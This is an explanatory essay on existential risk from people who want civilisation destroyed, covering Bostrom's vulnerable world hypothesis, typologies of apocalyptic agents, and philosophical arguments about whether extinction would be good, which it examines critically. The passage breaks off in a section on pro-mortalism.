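# People who want civilisation destroyed, and the case for restricting dangerous technology

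## The argument in outline

A small number of people believe that humanity, or at least civilisation, should end, and a few of them have tried to bring this about. So far they have lacked the means. Since about 2000, several scientists and philosophers have argued that this may change. In their view, as technology gives more people greater destructive power, someone who wants to use it against everyone will eventually be able to, so societies should restrict access to the most dangerous technologies. The debate is part of the study of existential risk, the risk of events that would cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

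The argument's best-known illustration is an invented history in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). It starts from real events. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in his newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the extraction of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These are so difficult and expensive to produce that only nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote, and no group outside a government is known ever to have had one. Bostrom then changes one fact and supposes that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

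The Szilard of this story sees that he must keep his discovery secret, but finds that he can't. Few other physicists will stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them would spread the secret. He wins over Albert Einstein, and they persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories. Physicists who have lost their field wonder why, and some of them work it out. Laboratory staff let slip details, spies carry the secret abroad, and scientists in other countries make the discovery on their own.

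The government's other option is to remove the ingredients, but no civilisation can run without metal. The government can close glass factories, but pieces of glass are everywhere, and people hide their batteries before the police come for them. Nihilists, extortionists, people bent on revenge and people who just want to see what happens then begin destroying cities. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, the survivors leave the towns and live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance, and anyone who keeps the wrong materials is executed on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society is too broken for anyone to build another bomb. Whoever rebuilds it will face the same danger as soon as they relearn how to make sheet glass and electric current.

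In Bostrom's thought experiment, the people who blow up the cities are no worse than the people of the real 1930s. The only difference is the physics, which makes nuclear weapons easy to build. Nobody chose the physics of the real world, so Bostrom writes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard."

### Six premises and a conclusion

The case for restricting access to dangerous technology turns that story into a general argument. It has six premises.

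1. Some people want civilisation destroyed and would act on the wish.
2. The means of destroying it are spreading to many more people.
3. Once enough people have the means, some of them will also have the motive.
4. The threat of punishment does not stop such people.
5. One successful attack, or a few, could do damage that nobody can undo.
6. Limiting access to the means prevents more harm than it costs.

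Therefore those who control access to the means ought to limit it.

Bostrom calls the people in the first premise the "apocalyptic residual". They are the actors who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves, whatever their motive, such as ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or an extortion plot. He argues that such people exist because human beings are so varied that some fraction would choose any given action, however imprudent, immoral or self-defeating.

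The second premise concerns tools. In *Agential Risks*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) observes that some advanced technologies are becoming both more powerful and easier for small groups and individuals to obtain, so the number of people able to do serious harm keeps growing. Access matters as well as power, because a weapon that only a large state can build does not add to that number. The number can also grow when causing harm requires less skill. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, raised this worry in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he described most individual attackers as disturbed and unpredictable, and suggested that the unskilled among them might have had the most to gain from AI that made it much easier to kill many people.

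Bostrom reaches the third premise by appealing to the law of large numbers, the rule that the share of people with some trait in a large group tends to be close to the chance that any one person has it. If a randomly chosen person has even a small chance of wanting to set off such destruction, a large enough group of capable people will almost certainly include some who want to. He adds that the idea would be on everyone's mind after a first attack. Bostrom calls it a "Type-1 vulnerability" when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that these people make devastation extremely likely.

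Bostrom agrees that catching more offenders is worthwhile and would discourage many of them. But he thinks that with a sufficiently destructive technology, deterrence would fall short "even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught", because members of the apocalyptic residual do not act from ordinary motives and have already accepted serious harm to themselves.

The fifth premise allows for two routes to disaster. In the easy-bombs story, hundreds of people bring civilisation down by each destroying a city, and they need no common plan or knowledge of one another. With a sufficiently contagious and lethal disease, a single release might be enough. Bostrom sets the threshold for "civilisational devastation" well below extinction, at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts longer than a decade. Other writers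 are concerned with extinction, which is harder to deal with because societies usually learn to control a danger after it has hurt them. As Torres (2016) points out in *Who would destroy the world?*, an existential catastrophe could happen only once, so societies could not learn from it.

The first five premises describe a danger and only the sixth concerns a remedy, so a person could accept the first five and still prefer a different remedy. Bostrom largely does. In his story, restricting access is hopeless because glass, metal and batteries were in every home before anyone knew they were dangerous. The case for limiting access therefore applies to technologies that are still scarce enough to withhold. Bostrom thinks that controls on materials and equipment work very well against some threats and are useless against others. He looks to intensive surveillance and strong global governance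 for a general solution, though he declines to say whether these would be desirable on balance. *How vulnerable is the world?*, a shorter essay for general readers by Bostrom and van der Merwe, proposes starting with partial measures, such as licences for some kinds of biological work and limits on who may own a machine that makes DNA.

### Dual-use capability

Most of the technologies in question are dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge, equipment or software can serve beneficial and destructive ends. Torres gives the example of uranium-enriching centrifuges, which can be used to make fuel for a nuclear power station or material for a bomb. Little would be lost by withholding a technology that was good only for destruction, but withholding a dual-use one means giving up its benefits too. Someone who refuses to sell a centrifuge to a would-be bomb-maker still has to decide whether to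 sell one to an electricity company.

"Dual-use" once referred only to things with both a civilian and a military use, and the worry was that a foreign army might get hold of them. Recent writers apply it to anything that anyone can use for good or harm. The wider meaning suits an argument about individuals, but it also covers a great deal of ordinary science and industry. Nearly all the people who work there are harmless, and they would bear most of the burden of any restriction. That burden could become very large. In Bostrom's story, an imaginary government deprives everyone of windows and electric light to keep a few people from making bombs.

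### Why the motive matters on its own

People who work on catastrophic risk also worry about accidents, crime and war, any of which could involve the same dangerous technologies. They consider people who want to destroy civilisation separately because most security measures rely on self-interest, which such people lack.

A laboratory worker who handles a dangerous virus doesn't want to catch it, so she wants the training, the protective suit and the alarm to work, and she will usually report a leak. Even clumsy safety rules can do a lot of good when the people who follow them share their purpose. Torres distinguishes "error" from "terror" along these lines, and thinks that far more people might cause a catastrophe by mistake than would on purpose. The motive is still worth studying, whether or not malice is the larger danger, because malice needs different precautions.

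Criminals usually do harm to get something. A kidnapper wants the ransom and the freedom to spend it, so the police can bargain with him and the courts can deter him. Political violence is much the same. Torres notes that the Irish Republican Army could hardly have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity, and that most terrorist groups and nearly all governments have aims that require some people to survive. Even suicide bombers, according to Torres, generally die for a group they expect to outlive them.

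Nuclear strategy relies heavily on self-interest. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had weapons that could survive a surprise attack and strike back, and many strategists believe that this kept the peace between them, because neither government wanted to be destroyed in return. The threat of retaliation would not deter someone who wants everyone destroyed. Bribery would not work either, since money is useful only if the world continues. The remaining options are to keep the means of destruction out of the person's reach, intervene before the attack, change the person's mind or limit the damage.

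A motive this rare matters little while few people have the power to act on it. Bostrom compares nuclear weapons with a doomsday disease. If only one in a million of those able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to do so, nobody need worry much about a handful of governments with that ability. Governments are dangerous because ordinary motives, above all the fear that the other side will shoot first, can push them towards an attack. If millions of people could each release a doomsday disease, ordinary motives would stop nearly all of them, and the one in a million would become the problem. The argument is therefore mostly about the future. Torres thinks that some kinds of people would pose a danger only after world-destroying technologies had become widely available.

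### How the idea developed

The worry about individuals arose from new technologies at the turn of the century. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in a *Wired* article, *Why the future doesn't need us*, that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) threatened to make humans an endangered species. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and huge plants, but Joy feared that with the new technologies knowledge alone might be enough, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups or even single people.

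Three years later Martin Rees, the British Astronomer Royal, described the same fear in an article to accompany his book *Our Final Century?*. He imagined "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine", where one person's irrational act or mistake would kill everyone. He doubted that the world would reach that point, because such a situation might be too unstable to arise at all, like a very tall house of cards. He expected that millions of people would first each become able to cause harm on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the day, and that society would slowly corrode because everyone knew the attacks couldn't be prevented. In his book Rees put civilisation's chances of reaching the 22nd century at no better than even. Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, a review for the *Independent*, called that figure eye-catching but "pretty much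 guesswork".

*Is humanity on the eve of destruction?* (Physics Today, 2006) reported a lecture at the Hay book festival in which Rees said that a global village would have its "global village idiots", and that with such power "just one could be too many". He had in mind people with the mentality of an arsonist or a designer of computer viruses more than religious fundamentalists. Apart from such sketches, early writers on existential risk said little about who would cause the destruction.

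Torres made this complaint in two 2016 articles, arguing that researchers had examined the dangerous technologies in detail but lumped the possible users together as "terrorists", "psychopaths" or "rogue states" and said little about what any of them wanted. Torres illustrated the point with a thought experiment about two worlds. In one, nearly every citizen has access to many weapons that could destroy the planet. In the other, a quarter of the population has access to a single such weapon. If the first world is populated by pacifists and the second by psychopaths, the second is more dangerous, even though it has fewer weapons and fewer people with access to them. A catastrophe of this sort takes both a tool and an agent (Torres calls the pair an "agent-tool coupling"), so an estimate of the risk that leaves out either is of little use. Torres then sorted the possible agents by their aims.

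In a 2019 paper, Bostrom again treats the destroyers as one group and asks what kind of world could survive them. He says the present world is in a "semi-anarchic default condition", meaning that states can't reliably stop every individual from breaking the law, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and human motives are very diverse, with the apocalyptic residual at the far end. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" holds that if technology keeps advancing while those conditions last, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. He calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but adds that, on the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

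## What counts as wanting civilisation destroyed

The first premise of the argument for restricting access is that some people want civilisation destroyed and would act on that wish. Read loosely, the premise could cover a cult that looks forward to a world war, a philosopher who thinks the planet would be better off without people, and a hacker who would shut down a city for money. These people differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and some pose no danger. Whether the premise is true depends on how much destruction a person has to want and how far they would go to cause it.

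### Four aims

Torres's early articles dealt mainly with who the dangerous people were and what drove them. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) suggested four things such people might be trying to do: kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, set off worldwide violence or an apocalyptic war, and make humanity extinct.

According to Torres, many dangerous people have only one of these as their ultimate goal, but the goals can overlap, and one can be a step towards another. A cult may want a world war only because it expects a better world to follow. Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber known as the Unabomber, wanted to end industrial society, and Torres thinks any deaths along the way would have been incidental to him.

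An observer can infer little about a person's aim from his motive. Torres calls the two "largely orthogonal", meaning they vary more or less independently. Kaczynski and the Gaia Liberation Front, a radical environmental group, both appealed to the good of wild nature, but Kaczynski wanted people to live without modern technology, while the group wanted humans to be extinct. People can also have the same aim for different reasons. In *Existential Terrorism* (2023), the terrorism researchers Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest that one person might want humanity gone to save other species, another because a personal trauma had made him hate everyone, and a third because he was ill and believed he had been ordered to end the world. A negative utilitarian, who believes that morality consists in reducing suffering and that happiness counts for little or nothing, might even want human extinction out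 of kindness.

The motives of someone who wants civilisation destroyed matter most to anyone hoping to change that person's mind, while their aims help predict what kind of weapon they would look for. Kallenborn and Ackerman give the example of RISE, a radical environmental group that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of enlightened revolutionaries. The revolutionaries would need somewhere to live, so RISE had no use for any method that left the planet uninhabitable. FJehn (2026) reports in *Who shapes global risk?* that the Gaia Liberation Front ruled out nuclear war as too destructive. Someone who wanted to end all suffering, including that of animals, would have no such reason to spare the planet.

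Extinction is the most demanding of the four aims. A person is omnicidal if he wants every human being dead and would act on it. RISE does not quite qualify, because it meant to spare its own members. Torres requires both that the person place no value on his own survival and that he want everyone else to die. Many people have met only one of these conditions. Some religious groups have sought destruction on a huge scale but expected to survive it, while the members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves in 1997 and left everyone else alone. In 2016 Torres knew of no notable group that had met both.

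### How much destruction

Bostrom sets his threshold for "civilisational devastation" below extinction, at 15 per cent of humanity dead or global output down by more than half for over a decade. With about eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of the population, that is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. The economic threshold is also far worse than the Great Depression. Bostrom notes that global output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less then, and had mostly recovered within a few years.

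He chose this level with remedies in mind. Someone who distrusts government surveillance might still accept a great deal of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region, so drastic measures can be worth discussing even for disasters that wouldn't end the species. The threshold therefore depends on the harm done, regardless of intent. A man who tried to kill everyone and killed a fifth of humanity would cross it, and so would several hundred people who each attacked one city without thinking about civilisation.

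A different measure would include different people. Torres's 2016 article covered existential catastrophes, which include any permanent and severe fall in the quality of life as well as extinction. A lasting worldwide tyranny would qualify, so Torres discusses al-Qaeda, which wants to impose its version of religious law on the whole world, and "dominionist" Christians, who want to run society according to the Bible and whom nobody classes as terrorists. Kallenborn and Ackerman treat tyranny separately because not all scholars accept it as an existential risk, and they note that including it would add possible culprits. They expect that Hitler or Stalin would have taken over the world if he could.

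It makes sense to exclude would-be world rulers from an argument about people whom threats can't stop, because a dictator needs subjects and has a great deal to lose. Kallenborn and Ackerman's main definition of existential terrorism excludes them, since it requires the attacker to aim at human extinction, a global collapse of civilisation, or something so close to either that the difference doesn't matter. But Kallenborn and Ackerman also apply the term to acts that might cause such harm unintentionally. For example, a group might have some reason of its own to sabotage a mission to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. Such sabotage would be a serious danger and belongs on a complete list of dangers, but the saboteurs might not want civilisation destroyed.

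### From expecting the end to planning it

A person can expect the end of the world, think it would be good, wish for it, be willing to cause it, or plan to cause it. News reports and academic studies often describe all of these as "apocalyptic" without distinguishing between them.

Expecting the end of the world is very common. In a 2010 Pew poll that Torres cites, 41 per cent of Americans said that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050, but hardly any of them use violence to hasten his return. Kallenborn and Ackerman make a similar point about groups who believe that a corrupt world must perish before a better one can begin. These believers are dangerous only if they think they must destroy the world themselves, and the rest are generally content to prepare and wait.

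A person can believe that the end of civilisation would be good without wanting it to happen or being willing to hurt anyone. For example, a philosopher may conclude that an empty world would contain less suffering and still hope that her grandchildren live to be old. Someone having a bad day may wish for civilisation to end without believing that this would be good for anyone or being willing to hurt people.

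The argument depends on people who are willing to cause the end of civilisation. Its third premise is that once enough people have the means, some of them will also have the motive. The important number is therefore the motive rate, which is the share of a population who would carry out such an act if they could. This excludes the huge and mostly harmless group of people who only expect the end or approve of it in theory. Counting only people with plans would miss many of those who matter, since few people plan something they believe to be impossible. A person who would release a doomsday disease if he had one may have no plan today, and the police would have no reason to notice him.

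Willingness is also very hard to observe. After the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, the scholar of religion Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed several of its members. According to FJehn's summary of his findings, they had expected outside powers to start a nuclear war and hoped to be among the survivors who would rebuild the world and hold power in Japan. Kallenborn and Ackerman write that the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe the group must start the apocalypse itself. Both accounts could be true, because a leader can be willing to cause what his followers only expect. The interviews also took place after the attack, some of them in prison, where members had good reason to play down what they had wanted.

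FJehn also cites Justin Meggitt, who warned in 2020 that the label "apocalyptic terrorism" produces false positives. Members of groups such as Islamic State disagree about the end of the world, and their leaders have used talk of it to attract recruits or keep members in hard times. Someone who read only the propaganda would overestimate how many members want the world to end.

Torres suggests a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth has access to a doomsday button, and asks who would press it. In the later version that FJehn describes, the button instantly kills all humans, and anyone who would press it counts as an apocalyptic agent. This usefully separates people who would act from people who only wish. But pressing a button is quick, effortless and certain to work, while a real attack would probably take a long time and might well fail. In one of Bostrom's imaginary cases, it takes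 five semi-skilled people a year. Some people who would press the button in a moment of despair would recover, quarrel with the others or give up well before the year ended.

How other people would answer the button question is mostly guesswork. Torres thinks Kaczynski would probably have pressed a button that ended modern civilisation, but Kaczynski's bombs were never meant to end it, so they are poor evidence of what he would have done. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote Pentti Linkola, a Finnish environmental thinker, as saying that he would press a button and sacrifice himself without hesitating "if it meant millions of people would die". That is a clear statement of willingness, though he spoke of millions of deaths rather than everyone's, and he could say it without having to act on it.

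### The apocalyptic residual

Bostrom defines the members of the apocalyptic residual by what they would do, so they don't have to want civilisation destroyed. An omnicidal person would belong to this group, but so would many people who aren't hostile to humanity. Some want revenge on those who wronged them, some want to extort money, and some are just curious to see what happens.

Bostrom supports this variety of motives by pointing to malicious computer hackers. Some have crippled the services of whole cities for ransom, and others seem to have done economic damage out of political conviction or curiosity. He accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would write a computer virus, but suspects that the social and psychological causes may be similar. The comparison makes it plausible that people would commit mass destruction for many different reasons, but it doesn't indicate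 how many people would.

Because the group is so mixed, Bostrom's argument could succeed even if almost nobody wanted humanity extinct. In his story about easily made nuclear bombs, civilisation falls because hundreds of people each destroy a city. One might hate his former employer, and another might have misjudged a ransom demand. The argument may therefore need only a weaker first premise, that some people would commit acts of mass destruction which, alone or together, bring civilisation down.

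How many people count depends on the weapon. If each bomb destroys one city, anyone willing to destroy a city counts. If the weapon is a disease that spreads around the world from a single release, a man who hates his employer would have to accept the deaths of his own children, his friends and billions of strangers. Far fewer people would knowingly cause that, though some might release the disease in the mistaken belief that it would stay where they put it.

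Including this mixture of motives makes it more plausible that somebody would destroy a city, but it also weakens the premise that punishment doesn't stop such people. A man who wants to see what happens when a city explodes may lose interest if he expects to die in prison, and an extortionist wants to be free to spend the money. Bostrom's definition avoids this problem by counting only people who would go ahead even if they would suffer severely for it, but that excludes many extortionists and most of the merely curious.

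*The map of agents which may create x-risks*, a forum post, claims instead that once many kinds of people, even teenagers, can get dangerous technology, the number of people who have it will matter and their exact motives will not. That may be right for a weapon so easy to use that a passing impulse is enough. For anything harder, an attacker's motive affects whether he keeps working, whom he is willing to kill and whether anyone can buy him off.

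### Hard cases

The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks people to stop having children so that humanity dies out. A committed member thinks extinction would be good, wishes for it and, by staying childless, does a little to bring it about. But as Torres notes, the movement rejects violence and coercion, so a member who accepts its principles is neither omnicidal nor part of the apocalyptic residual. She would refuse to press a button that killed everyone, or one that painlessly sterilised everyone without their agreement.

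In 2010 James Lee took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters near Washington and demanded, among other things, that people stop having babies. Torres thinks he would probably have sterilised all of humanity if he could. That would have caused extinction without directly killing anyone, so the word "omnicidal" fits him badly, but he would still have been imposing extinction on everyone else. The movement's members wanted much the same future as Lee, but they would leave other people a choice, and he probably wouldn't have. A security service would therefore be wasting its time if it put the movement's supporters on a list of potential world-destroyers.

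A blackmailer might build a doomsday device and threaten to use it unless governments pay him. He wants none of Torres's four outcomes for its own sake. If he is bluffing, he isn't part of the residual, although his device might go off by accident. If he would really use it when governments refused, he is part of the residual, even though he would have much preferred the money. Other people can't tell whether he is bluffing, and he may not know himself until the deadline passes. He could also set the device to go off automatically unless he stops it, and then changing his mind would help only if he were still free to stop it. Unlike someone who wants everyone dead, he can be bargained with, though someone else may then make the same threat.

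Some mass murderers want to die and to take with them as many as possible of the people they hate. One who hates his schoolmates but would not harm a stranger in another country is not omnicidal. Torres thinks it plausible that the two students who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 would have pressed a doomsday button if their hatred had extended to the whole world. One of them, Eric Harris, does seem to meet that condition, since FJehn reports that he wrote in his diaries of wanting to kill mankind. A killer who hated only his schoolmates would not meet it, but he might still destroy a city if he had a bomb that could do it. He could therefore belong to the residual in a world where such bombs were easy to make, but not in one where the only available weapon was a global disease.

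Someone acting on a grudge can also stop well short of murder. In 2004 Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who had lost a long dispute with his town over planning rules, drove an armoured bulldozer through one building after another and then shot himself. Nobody else died, and Torres reports that sympathetic residents believed he had taken care not to hurt anyone. He was destructive and suicidal, but nobody could have inferred from that alone whether he was willing to kill.

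The last case is a leader who accepts annihilation in order to win. Most leaders who endanger the world accept only a risk of disaster, often for ordinary reasons. Bostrom imagines that the scientists building the first atomic bomb had calculated a 1 per cent chance that testing it would set fire to the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Their leaders might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would have ended in nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. Bostrom classes such dangers separately, as "Type-2a", because they arise when powerful actors with normal motives have strong incentives to do something terrible.

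A leader who would go ahead even if he were certain that everyone would die doesn't want the world to end, since he would rather win and survive, but threats of retaliation would not deter him. Bostrom's definition, as worded, places him in the apocalyptic residual. Restricting what private citizens can buy or learn would not stop him, because he already commands the weapons. A more cautious leader could cause the same result by miscalculating. Torres points out that a government hoping to gain power through a nuclear attack would have to guess how many missiles it could fire without causing a nuclear winter that killed everyone, including its own people.

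The researcher Luke Kemp thinks that people worried about the end of the world should pay more attention to large institutions. FJehn describes Kemp's "Agents of Doom" as including the arms industry, fossil fuel companies and large technology firms, which put everyone at risk in pursuit of profit or advantage. Torres now wants researchers to study these institutions alongside the people who set out to cause a catastrophe. Kemp may well be right about where most of the danger lies today, but these institutions lack the motive described in the first premise. They need the world to continue, so laws, lawsuits and treaties can influence them in ways that would not work on someone who wants everybody dead.

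## Moral arguments that human extinction would be good

Some people conclude that humanity should end because of moral arguments rather than hatred. These arguments start from a belief about what matters, such as the relief of suffering, the good of other species or the happiness of future machines. Philosophers made some of them because they believed the conclusion, and others to discredit a theory that led to it. Almost all of the arguments are about whether extinction would be good, which is a separate question from whether anyone may kill to bring it about. Most of the philosophers in the debate think that no one may.

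### The benevolent world-exploder

The best-known of these arguments began as an objection to negative utilitarianism. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Karl Popper had proposed replacing the pursuit of the greatest happiness with a more modest aim, "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". The philosopher R. N. Smart gave this principle its name in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) and asked his readers to imagine a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. He argued as follows.

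1. The right act is the one that leaves the least suffering.
2. If people go on living, there will be some suffering before they die.
3. The weapon would kill everyone without causing any suffering.
4. Therefore the ruler has a duty to use it.

Smart called this ruler a "benevolent world-exploder" and thought that using the weapon would obviously be wicked. Living people will certainly suffer, and the example stipulates that the weapon is painless, so he blamed the principle that only suffering counts. He added that, on this principle, a painless murder does the victim a favour. The victim's family may grieve or lose their income, and society might fall apart without a law against murder, but a government could avoid these problems by licensing some murders. Anyone who also counts happiness can explain why such murders are wrong, because the victims would have enjoyed much of the life they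 lost.

Simon Knutsson (2019), who has written the fullest reply to this argument, reports that the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had already made it in 1955 against one of his own theories.

Popper himself was probably not a negative utilitarian. As Toby Ord notes in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Popper was looking for practical principles of public policy, and he put reducing suffering alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. J. J. C. Smart, in *Negative utilitarianism* (1989), thought that charitable readers should not take Popper for a negative utilitarian in the sense that his brother, R. N. Smart, had meant. R. N. Smart had anticipated the defence that Popper also opposed tyranny. He argued that tyranny is wrong largely because it makes people miserable in the long run, and that with a world-exploder "there is no long run to worry about". Someone who believed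 that reducing suffering came first would have to let that aim override the rule against tyranny.

### What negative utilitarians reply

Some negative utilitarians respond to Smart by changing the theory. The website Socrethics describes philosophers who add human rights as a side constraint, a limit that nobody may cross even to reduce suffering. This forbids the ruler to use the weapon, but these philosophers have to give up the claim Smart attacked, that only suffering counts.

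Others would minimise something other than suffering. The anonymous *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* describes one version of the theory that counts suffering and another that counts frustrated preferences. Nearly everyone wants to go on living, and many people want humanity to continue after them, so killing everyone would frustrate an enormous number of strong preferences. The FAQ holds that killing someone violates their preference to live even though they are no longer there to mind. But it admits that the future may contain so many people that their unmet preferences would outweigh those of everyone alive today, in which case extinction would still be best in theory. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Matti Häyry (2023) bases a version of the theory on needs instead of pleasure and pain, also to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

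The remaining replies leave the theory as it is and deny that anyone who believes it should try to destroy the world. One, made in the FAQ, is that nearly everyone else would see such an attempt as close to the worst thing a negative utilitarian could do, so it would turn possible allies into enemies. The FAQ argues that this would be a mistake even if reducing suffering were the only aim, because an empty future is only slightly better than a decent one in which people care about suffering, while a decent future is far better than a terrible one. On this view, negative utilitarians should join with others to prevent the terrible futures.

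An attempt to cause extinction might also fail. Knutsson doubts that a nuclear war would kill everyone, and thinks that killing everyone with a disease would be extremely difficult. He considers artificial intelligence one of the most feasible means, but it might also create many more beings who could suffer. The survivors of a failed attempt would suffer a great deal, and the FAQ warns that a civilisation rebuilt after a collapse might have crueller values than the present one.

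Even a successful attempt might not reduce suffering for long. If only humans died, wild animals would take over the land people now occupy, and nobody would be left who might one day help them. If all sentient life died, it could evolve again. Humans who survived might also reduce suffering on other planets, or settle regions of space that a crueller species would otherwise settle. Knutsson describes these possibilities as well as the opposite one, that humans might spread suffering through space if they survive. He doesn't claim to know which effect would be larger.

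He also mentions a stranger argument from decision theory. The universe may be so large that it contains many beings who reason much as we do. A person's decision to kill everyone on his planet is then evidence about what similar beings are likely to do on theirs, and some of those beings will have values he finds horrible. On some theories of rational choice, that is a reason not to do it.

None of these practical replies answers Smart, because his imaginary weapon cannot fail and he was asking whether the theory was true. They are more useful as answers to a real person who might act on the theory, but they protect the rest of humanity only while that person finds them convincing. Someone who came to believe that his plan would work and that the future was sure to be terrible would lose most of his reasons for holding back, unless he also thought killing was wrong whatever the results.

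### Killing everyone in order to replace them

Philosophers who reject negative utilitarianism because of Smart's example often prefer traditional utilitarianism, the view that people should produce the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. Knutsson argues that this does not avoid the problem, because traditional utilitarianism could also justify destroying the world.

Suppose that the future of everyone now alive and their descendants will contain 100 units of happiness and 60 of suffering, a net total of 40. Someone can kill them all painlessly and create new beings whose future will contain 300 units of happiness and 200 of suffering, a net total of 100. A traditional utilitarian must conclude that this person ought to do it, but a negative utilitarian must conclude the opposite, since suffering would rise from 60 units to 200.

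Knutsson imagines a paradise without any suffering, where someone could kill the inhabitants and replace them with beings whose total happiness would be very slightly greater. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this person should do it. It also implies that people should end the world without replacing anyone if they expect the future to contain more suffering than happiness.

The philosopher Dale Jamieson reported in 1984 that the replacement argument had led many philosophers to reject traditional utilitarianism. Knutsson found that academics had barely mentioned the replacement argument since, although they kept repeating Smart's argument against the rival theory.

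Traditional and negative utilitarians can both answer that nobody is likely to be in such a position, that the attempt would probably fail, or that working with others gets better results. R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism against similar examples by arguing that people do the most good by developing a firm character instead of calculating the results of each act. A person with such a character would never kill everyone. Knutsson objects that utilitarianism would still make the killing right, whatever anyone's character. If enough happiness were at stake, it might even be best for at least one president or dictator to be willing to do it.

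Knutsson thinks that killing to prevent suffering, as a negative utilitarian might, is if anything easier to defend than killing someone to make room for a happier person, which people don't accept. They do accept some killing that prevents something worse, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots a man who is about to commit murder.

Knutsson defends negative utilitarianism and criticises its rivals. He says he gives no weight to happiness "Because there is no positive well-being, and there will never be any." He reports that he has never had an experience he would place above neutral, and that even his major accomplishments brought mainly relief. Most people would say they have had such experiences. Knutsson suspects that some of them are misreading or misremembering their feelings, but he bases his argument on the claim that people can choose what to call an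 experience, and he concedes that it may establish no more than that.

He shows only that pointing to world destruction cannot settle the choice between the two kinds of utilitarianism. A reader equally appalled by both results may decide that both theories leave something out, such as a right not to be killed. His paper also widens the range of people who could reason their way to killing everyone to include some who want as much happiness as possible.

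### Benatar's asymmetry

The South African philosopher David Benatar argues that it is always a harm to come into existence. He is the most prominent defender of antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence. The magazine Areo's *Anti-Natalism* (2019), an article by a critic, sets out the four claims that he starts from:

1. Suffering is bad.
2. Well-being is good.
3. The absence of suffering is good.
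4. The absence of well-being is not bad unless someone is deprived of it.

Benatar applies the third claim, that the absence of pain is good, even where nobody exists to enjoy that absence. He then compares a world in which a person exists with one in which that person never does.

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
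| Well-being | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

Benatar argues that never existing is better than existing in terms of suffering and no worse in terms of well-being, because nobody is there to miss the pleasures. He concludes that it is better never to exist, even for someone who would have felt only a single moment of pain.

*Antinatalism and the Consent Argument* (Sam Woolfe, 2020) illustrates the idea with Mars. Nobody is sad that Mars has no happy inhabitants, but someone who imagines a Mars full of suffering creatures may well be glad that no such creatures exist. Many people also think a couple ought not to have a child who would live in agony, but few think a couple ought to have one just because it would be happy. Benatar's four claims would explain both beliefs.

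Critics have mostly attacked the third claim. As Woolfe notes, many deny that the absence of pain can be good when it is good for no one. If an empty Mars is neutral rather than good, then never existing has no advantage to weigh against the pleasures of a happy life, and existing could be better. Benatar's opponents can also explain the belief about children without a special rule for people who don't exist, by holding that people have a stronger duty not to cause harm than to provide benefits.

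The asymmetry argument applies even to a life whose only pain is a single pinprick, so it does not show how bad life is. Few people would give up having children over a pinprick. Benatar therefore adds a second argument, that human life is "actually quite awful", as Knutsson quotes him. He believes people fail to notice because they are biased towards optimism, adapt to bad conditions and compare themselves with others who are no better off. The obvious objection is that if someone feels her life is good, that is good evidence that it is. Benatar accepts that a cheerful outlook makes a life somewhat better, but denies that it is enough to make most lives good.

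If everyone took his advice, humanity would die out within about a century. Häyry, himself an antinatalist, accepts in *Confessions of an Antinatalist Philosopher* (2024) that people who want no births at all have to justify this result. They also have to say whether they mean only humans, all creatures that can feel, all organic life or even conscious machines.

Benatar thinks an earlier extinction would be better than a later one, but in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) he distinguishes a species that dies out from one that is killed off, and he opposes the killing. His asymmetry applies only to people who don't yet exist, who lose nothing if they never exist. A living person has an interest in continuing to live. Benatar argues that death is bad for her because it deprives her of whatever good lay ahead, and because it annihilates her, which is bad even when little good lay ahead. A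 life can therefore be worth continuing even if it would have been better not to start it.

### What pro-mortalism adds, and what violence adds

Pro-mortalism is the view that it is better for those already alive to die. Several philosophers think Benatar's premises commit him to it. In *Better to Return Whence We Came* (2022), Ema Sullivan-Bissett argues that the human predicament, as Benatar describes it, is a fate worse than death. This is a criticism of Benatar, and it doesn't require her to accept his gloomy description.

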